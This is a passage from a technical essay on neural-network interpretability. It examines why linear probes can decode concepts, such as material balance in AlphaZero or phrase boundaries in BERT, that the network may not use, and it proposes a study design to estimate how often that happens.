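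Publication bias could lower the observed share further, since a successful intervention is easier to publish than one that had no effect. But the incentive is reversed for papers about the gap between decoding and use, because their most striking result is a decodable concept that the network doesn't use. The BERT study is one of these papers, and it supplies the only two inert concepts in the table of counts.

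The list can also grow without limit. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a paper on finding the shortcuts that networks rely on, warns that using probe accuracy to measure importance gives false positives for concepts that merely correlate with the network's activations or with the outcome. If a chess network uses material balance, for example, a probe can probably also accurately predict whether one side is at least two pawns ahead, or how many more pieces one side has lost than the other. Adding these correlates to the list increases the number of decodable concepts, even if the network uses only material balance.

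Arbitrary concepts are even easier to produce. If linear probes can recover which piece stands on each square, another linear probe can recover any weighted sum of that information, such as the number of White's pieces on the a-, d- and g-files minus the number of Black's pieces on the other five. Every choice of weights defines another decodable concept, and very few should matter in chess. If a list has 100 used concepts, adding 100 arbitrary unused ones makes the unused share 50%, and adding 10,000 makes it 99%. The unused share of "all decodable concepts" is therefore not meaningful until someone specifies how to sample them.

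### How much of an activation an output can read

A simple calculation shows why most arbitrary directions should have little effect. Suppose the output is a linear function of an activation with d numbers, and that it depends on r independent directions. Choose a direction of length 1 at random. Its squared entries add up to 1, and by symmetry each has an average of 1/d in any set of perpendicular axes. If r of those axes span the directions that the output reads, the average squared overlap is

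r/d.

An output that gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss depends on only two directions in a layer, because adding the same amount to the three scores behind them leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the layer has 768 numbers, the squared overlap between a random direction and the plane spanned by those two averages 2/768, or 0.26%.

Almost no random direction has an overlap of exactly zero, so even here the number of unused directions depends on the threshold. When r is 2, the chance that a random direction's squared overlap exceeds t is

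(1 − t)^((d − 2)/2).

With 768 dimensions, about 98% of random directions fall below a threshold of 1%, but only about 32% fall below a threshold of 0.1%.

This case is idealised, because Leela's real value head is nonlinear and combines information from all 64 squares. If the concept is decoded from an earlier layer, the layers after it may also respond to many more directions. The calculation is also uninformative for networks that output many scores. BERT's last layer also has 768 numbers, but these determine scores for about 30,000 words. If those scores depend on every dimension, r/d is 1 and every direction affects BERT's output to some extent. Removing phrase boundaries still had almost no effect on its predictions when the words were visible, which suggests that the output depends only weakly on those directions.

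A probe for a real concept can identify influential features much more often than chance. In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, 22 of 16,384 features ranked in the top 200 both for closeness to the truth probe and for how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Two random lists of 200 would share about 2.4 features on average. Still, the other 178 features closest to the probe were not among the 200 most influential.

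*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) similarly reports that, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the features behind a probe's score are largely different from those that drive the model's generated text. Neither result gives the share of concepts that go unused, because a network could use a concept through only a few of the features that encode it.

### A study that could give a defensible rate

A better study would choose its list of concepts in advance and publish the result for every one. For chess, the list could combine Stockfish's terms with rules drawn at random from a fixed set of pieces, squares and relations, such as "a knight attacks a rook on the king's side". The researchers should report the two groups separately, because they represent different populations, and should resample related concepts together, as Kumar, Prasad and colleagues did. The 93 Stockfish terms in the AlphaZero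 study are variants of thirteen scores, so they provide much less information than 93 unrelated concepts would.

At each of several layers, a probe would have to predict the concept on new positions better than probes on an untrained network and on a control task. The researchers would then use two interventions that fail in different ways:

- Remove the concept with LEACE. This could miss a use if later layers compensate or if the network uses a nonlinear version of the concept.
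- Shift the activation by the difference between the averages for positions with and without the concept. This can detect a use that removal misses, but it may also produce an activation that the network never creates by itself.

The control should be a fake concept that goes through the same procedure and changes the activations by the same amount, not just along the same number of directions. The researchers would measure the effects on both heads in positions where the concept varies and could plausibly matter.

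A concept would count as used if both interventions had clearly larger effects than the control. It would count as inert if the confidence interval for each effect lay entirely below a threshold set in advance. A statistically insignificant result would not be enough, because it might only mean that there were too few positions. All other concepts would remain undetermined, and the paper would report a separate result for each layer and head.

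To measure sensitivity and specificity, the researchers also need concepts already known to be used or unused. They could train small Hex networks on boards with a coloured marker beside them. For half the networks, the colour would change a rule, such as which player moves next after a certain kind of connection. For the rest, the colour would have no effect. Because the marker is separate from the pieces, the researchers could change only its colour and confirm that only the first half of the networks change their play. Then they would run the full test on the encoded colour in both groups.

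A marker's colour is easier to encode than most game concepts, so some planted concepts should require computation, such as whether two marked cells belong to the same chain. Others should correlate with something useful. For example, in 80% of training positions the colour could match the player who is ahead. Without this variety, the measured error rates would probably be too low for concepts like king safety. Planted concepts that a probe can't decode would be excluded, because the error rates are needed only for decodable ones.

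The study would have to be large. If the true share is near one third, a study with a perfect test needs about 85 independent concepts to measure it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the test has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8, correcting for its errors doubles the width of the interval, so the study needs about 340 concepts. This assumes the researchers know the error rates exactly. Measuring the sensitivity to within 10 points would take about 80 planted unused concepts, and measuring the specificity to within 10 points would take about 60 planted used ones, though a single network could contain several of them.

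## Why networks keep information they do not use

Probes can find concepts that a network doesn't appear to use, even though training rewards only good predictions and gives no credit for carrying extra information. The information may have arrived with the input, or the probe may be detecting something correlated that the network does use. The network may also use the concept somewhere the researchers didn't test. In any of these cases, training may also put little pressure on the network to remove the information, which would help explain why it stays but not how it got there.

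### Material survives a random layer

AlphaZero's input describes the current position with twelve planes of 64 squares, one for each kind of piece on each side. A plane has a 1 wherever such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. Write these 12 × 64 = 768 numbers as a list x. The player's material advantage is then

M = Σₚ Σₛ cₚ xₚₛ = u · x,

where p runs over the kinds of piece and s over the squares. The value cₚ is 1 for the player's own pawns, 9 for their queen and so on, with a minus sign for the opponent's pieces. The list u repeats each cₚ 64 times.

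Suppose the first layer is linear, h = Ax + b, and that some matrix B undoes A, so that BA is the identity. Then x = B(h − b), and

M = u · B(h − b) = (Bᵀu) · h − (Bᵀu) · b.

This is a weighted sum of h plus a constant, which is the form of a linear probe. A probe with weights Bᵀu is right on every position. The derivation doesn't depend on what the layer was trained to do, or whether it was trained at all. If A has random entries and the layer has at least 768 outputs, a suitable B almost certainly exists. The argument also holds for a stack of such layers.

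A narrower layer, with only k outputs, loses part of the material total because a probe can recover only the part of u that is a combination of A's rows. If the 768 inputs were uncorrelated and varied equally, a probe on a random layer would reach an average r² of k/768, or one half for 384 outputs. Real chess positions don't meet these conditions, but the example shows that a layer too narrow to preserve the whole board can still leave material partly decodable.

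Whether the argument applies can depend on how a concept is worded. AlphaZero's input separates the pieces of the player to move from those of the opponent, whatever their colours. If M is the material advantage of the player to move, White's advantage is M when White is to move and −M when Black is. A weighted sum of the inputs cannot compute this, because it is the product of M and the side to move (+1 for White, −1 for Black). The same problem arises with black and white discs in Othello.

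### Nonlinear layers and skip connections

AlphaZero's layers are not linear. Each block ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Since

ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2,

half of z passes through, mixed with its absolute value. If another unit computes −z, a probe can subtract one from the other and recover z exactly. A random layer is unlikely to contain exact opposites, but if it has many units, a probe can find weights for which the unwanted terms nearly cancel.

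Simple features can survive several such layers in untrained networks. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) used small four-layer networks whose input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. Before training, a linear probe on the next-to-last layer recovered the value of a single input with at least 98% accuracy. Accuracy fell through the last few layers of AlexNet, one of the untrained image networks that Hermann and Lampinen probed, perhaps partly because they had narrowed two of those layers to as few as 29 units.

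Skip connections, which carry a copy of each block's input past the block's own computation, make information easier to keep. McGrath and colleagues give the formula for AlphaZero's blocks after the first as

zˡ = ReLU(zˡ⁻¹ + g(zˡ⁻¹)),

where zˡ is the activation after block l and g is what the block adds. Activations after a block are never negative, so if g is zero the block passes its input on unchanged. When g isn't zero, a concept encoded along some direction stays there unless g adds something that cancels or obscures it, or the ReLU cuts part of it off. A network without skip connections has to carry information forward through the weights of every layer, but in AlphaZero the information stays by default. The default isn't always the outcome, since the probe scores for threats and for the difference in piece count fell sharply after an early block.

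If a concept is inherited from the input, a probe should decode it about as well from an untrained network as from a trained one. The concept should also become harder to decode when the input no longer contains it in a simple form. For example, researchers could train a chess network on lists of moves instead of boards, as was done for Othello with Othello-GPT. If a probe could still decode material after training but not before, the network would have had to compute it.

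### Correlation with something the network uses

Whether a player has castled depends on earlier moves as well as the current position, but a white king on g1 beside a rook on f1 usually got there by castling. If a network uses the king's location to judge how safe the king is, a probe may therefore predict castling accurately, even if castling itself has no influence on the network's moves.

Researchers can check whether a probe for castling is only detecting the king's location by testing it on positions where the king reached g1 by ordinary moves as often as by castling. If the probe is only detecting location, its accuracy will drop to chance.

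Hermann and Lampinen tested whether networks trained to recognise one feature also separately encode a second feature correlated with it. In one version, networks learned to name one feature of an image, such as its shape, while a second feature, such as its colour, matched it in from 10% to 90% of the images. They then fitted and tested their probes on images in which the two features were independent, so a probe for the second feature could not succeed by detecting the first.

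The second feature was usually no easier to decode than in an untrained network, and often harder. The correlation made little difference until it reached 90%, where the second feature became slightly easier to decode. Training therefore rarely led the networks to encode a correlated feature separately. When a probe decodes an unused chess concept because it correlates with a feature the network uses, the probe is probably detecting the used feature.

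In another version, both features predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. The less favoured feature was sometimes harder to decode than before training, so training doesn't always make a predictive feature easier to decode.

### Use in another place

A concept that has no effect in one test may affect another output, other positions or an earlier layer. For example, information about phrase boundaries in BERT mattered little at the last layer but more in the middle layers. Huang and Chang decoded a count from object tokens after the last layer, where it could no longer affect the answer, although those tokens had influenced the answer in earlier layers.

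In chess, a network may keep some of these concepts because they matter in rare positions. A player with a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board usually beats a lone king. But the game is drawn if the bishop can't control the square where the pawn would promote and the defending king reaches that corner. To evaluate this ending, a network needs information about the colour of the bishop's squares. The same information may hardly affect its evaluation of most crowded positions, so a test on ordinary middlegames could miss that the network uses it.

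Lampinen and colleagues found that networks still encode rare features, but more weakly than common ones. They trained networks to report several features, some present in half the examples and others in only 10%. The networks learned all of them perfectly, but the rarer features accounted for less of the variation in the activations. A rare feature isn't quite the same as a rarely used one, because the networks had to report on every feature for every input.

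A network can also keep information that is useful only later in a sequence, as Rofin and colleagues' Othello network did with discs that mattered only for later moves. This explanation doesn't apply to AlphaZero in the same way, since its network evaluates each position separately and passes no activations to the next.

A network may also have used a concept earlier in its training. Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on an easy feature that matched the label 65% of the time and a hard one that matched it 90% of the time. Before training, a probe could decode the easy feature with about 75% accuracy. The probe's accuracy rose quickly at first, then declined as the networks learned the hard feature, but it stayed above chance.

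The two features were independent given the label, so we can calculate how much the easy one should matter to a network that has learned both. The hard feature contributes log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 to the log odds, and the easy one contributes log(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.6. The best answer therefore always follows the hard feature, although the easy one should still change the network's confidence. Similarly, a chess network might keep a crude piece count from early training after a better evaluation has mostly replaced it.

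These explanations predict that erasing the concept will have an effect somewhere, whether on the other head, in positions chosen because the concept matters there, at an earlier block, or in an earlier checkpoint. If careful tests in all these places find no effect, these explanations become unlikely.

### When the loss gives no reason to delete

Suppose a layer computes h = Wx, and that moving h along some direction v doesn't change the loss L. Then v · ∇ₕL = 0, where ∇ₕL is the gradient of the loss with respect to h, and

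vᵀ(∂L/∂W) = (v · ∇ₕL) xᵀ = 0.

Ordinary gradient descent therefore never changes vᵀW. The amount encoded along v is vᵀWx, so it also stays the same for any given x. If the random initial weights encoded information along v, the trained weights would still encode it. The argument is only approximate for Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, because Adam rescales the step for each weight separately and can move W along v.

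Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, changes the picture somewhat. AlphaZero's loss includes the penalty c‖θ‖², so with step size η, a weight that nothing else affects shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2cη at every step. In the training run that McGrath and colleagues describe, η starts at 0.2 and is ten times smaller after 100,000, 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000 steps. Over the full million steps, the values of η add up to about 24,400. If c were 0.0001, the weight would shrink to roughly e⁻⁴·⁹ of its original size, or 0.7%. (This leaves out momentum and normalisation, which would alter the figure.)

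A probe can offset such shrinkage by using weights more than 130 times as large. But a sparse probe penalises large weights, so it might miss a concept that is still present. Skip connections have no weights to decay. Once a concept is in the activation that a block copies forward, the block needs nonzero weights to cancel it, which weight decay discourages. Weight decay could therefore help preserve unused information in the later blocks.

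### Evidence that training suppresses some of it

In Hermann and Lampinen's picture experiment, training usually made the features that a network did not have to name harder to decode than before, so it did not simply leave unused features alone. Probes could still decode these features better than chance. The networks were AlexNet and ResNet-50, which has skip connections. Each training set had 3,430 images, with seven shapes, seven textures and seven colours, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

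Training a network to name a feature made that feature easier to decode, unless probes already decoded it perfectly. The pattern was the same for images of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet could identify each letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Training the network to name one letter made probes less accurate at identifying the other.

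These networks were trained with weight decay, which may explain some of the loss of information, but interference probably matters too. Before training, the later layers have random weights and respond to nearly everything, so an irrelevant feature makes the predictions worse. Training can fix this by weakening the feature's encoding or by making the later layers stop responding to it.

A network with two weights shows how this could lead to partial suppression. Let e be the strength with which the network encodes an irrelevant feature, and r the strength with which the output responds to it. The feature's contribution to the output is proportional to re, so let its contribution to the loss be (re)². With very small steps, gradient descent gives

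de/dt = −2r²e and dr/dt = −2e²r.

So e² − r² never changes. If e starts at 1 and r at 0.5, training reduces r to zero but e only to √0.75, or about 0.87. The feature then has no effect but is still almost fully encoded. If the starting values are swapped, the encoding disappears instead. In this example, whether the encoding survives depends on the initial weights, not on whether the feature is useful.

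### Competition for space

The output can't stop responding to a direction it needs for something else. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied this in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, using small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. With so little space, features have to share directions. The researchers arranged for two features, A and B, to lie in opposite directions along the same line.

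Each network first learned to keep its output for B near zero while its encoding of the features stayed fixed. The encoding was then free to change as 30 networks trained for another 5,000 steps in three different ways, without weight decay. The table shows the average strength of B's encoding and how well two kinds of probe could detect B, measured by AUC. The tree probe combines many decision trees, so it can find nonlinear patterns.

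| Further training | Strength of B's encoding | Linear probe | Tree probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| 15 other outputs, B varies | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| 15 other outputs, B always zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training the other outputs almost eliminated B's encoding, even though the loss no longer included B's output. When B was always zero in the training data, its encoding stayed exactly the same, as the zero-gradient argument predicts. The linear probe still did worse, presumably because the encodings of the other features had changed.

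Samanta and colleagues also prove a result that connects the two cases. If B is independent of the other features and the rest of the network stays fixed, the loss on the other outputs is

L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv,

where v is the vector that encodes B, σ² is B's variance and n is the number of outputs. The matrix H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Gradient descent shrinks the parts of v that affect those outputs and leaves any part that doesn't affect them unchanged.

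The tree probe's score of 0.718 shows that some information about B remained even after the linear probe's score had fallen almost to chance. That information was fragile, though, and the tree probe's score dropped to 0.506 when the researchers added noise equal to 10% of the activations' original size.

Unused features should interfere less with useful ones in a larger network. Each AlphaZero block has 16,384 numbers, more than twenty times the 768 that describe the current pieces, so it may have room for many unused features that cause little interference. In the experiment with the meaningless letter c, Ravichander and colleagues found the letter harder to decode from smaller networks that solved the task equally well. If a network keeps an unused chess concept because training puts little pressure on it to remove the concept, then narrower networks, or networks trained with more noise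 in their activations, should lose the concept without playing worse. Shrinking a network far enough would also remove useful features, so the comparison only makes sense between networks of equal strength.

### Why simple features stand out

A strong encoding doesn't necessarily mean a feature matters more to the network. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs to report an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. Yet according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the next-to-last layer and the hard one for only about 5%.

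Both encodings affected the answers. The researchers could reverse every answer about either feature, without changing any answer about the other, by adding or subtracting the difference between the average activations for that feature's two values. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller change to the activations.

Part of the gap arose because the networks learned the easy feature first. It narrowed when the researchers taught them the hard feature beforehand. A hard feature can also be computed in several ways, each with its own intermediate results, so its encoding is more spread out. When the researchers counted every pattern of the four inputs, rather than only whether their sum was odd, the gap disappeared for networks that had learned the hard feature first.

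The 2025 paper reports that such biases generally persist with weight decay or dropout, but in the 2024 experiments, networks trained with Adam and a moderate amount of dropout eventually favoured the hard feature slightly.

If chess networks have a similar bias, a method that looks for the largest patterns in their activations will find simple concepts first, whether or not they matter more for play. A sparse probe may also favor simple concepts, because it needs larger weights to read weakly encoded ones.

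### Simple and computed concepts in chess

Networks probably keep unused concepts that are weighted sums of the board, such as the number of pieces on the queen's side, because the input supplies them, skip connections carry them forward, and training puts little pressure on a wide network to remove them. In small networks that Hermann and Lampinen trained on 32 inputs, probes recovered individual inputs with about 80% accuracy even when those inputs were irrelevant to the label. But a feature that required combining two inputs was difficult to recover when the network didn't use it, even with nonlinear probes.

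A rook on a1 attacks a queen on a8 only if the six squares between them are empty, and a weighted sum of the board can't express that condition. If a probe decodes such threats much better after training, the improvement can't come from information carried over from the input. Gradient descent is also unlikely to build such a specific computation unless it helps the network's predictions at some point. An encoded threat that has no effect at block 18 is therefore more likely to be left over from use in an earlier block than to have been useless throughout.

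A network can compute something useful and make other, unused concepts decodable as a by-product. Suppose an early block computes which squares each side attacks, and later blocks use this only to find pieces that can be captured. The number of attacked squares, a rough measure of mobility, is a weighted sum of that block's results, so a probe can decode it just as it can decode material from the board. The probe's score will rise with training even if the network never uses mobility. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one would then wrongly suggest that training had produced the concept for its own sake.

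King safety probably involves both by-products and correlation. Stockfish's king safety score combines several considerations, including the pawns sheltering the king and the pieces attacking the squares around it. A chess network might use each of these without ever adding them up as Stockfish does, and a probe could still compute the total from the parts. To test this, researchers could change the encoding of one part at a time and measure how the value head's output changes. If the network uses Stockfish's total, changes that alter the total equally should have about the same effect, whichever part is changed. If the effects differ widely, the network is more likely using the parts separately.
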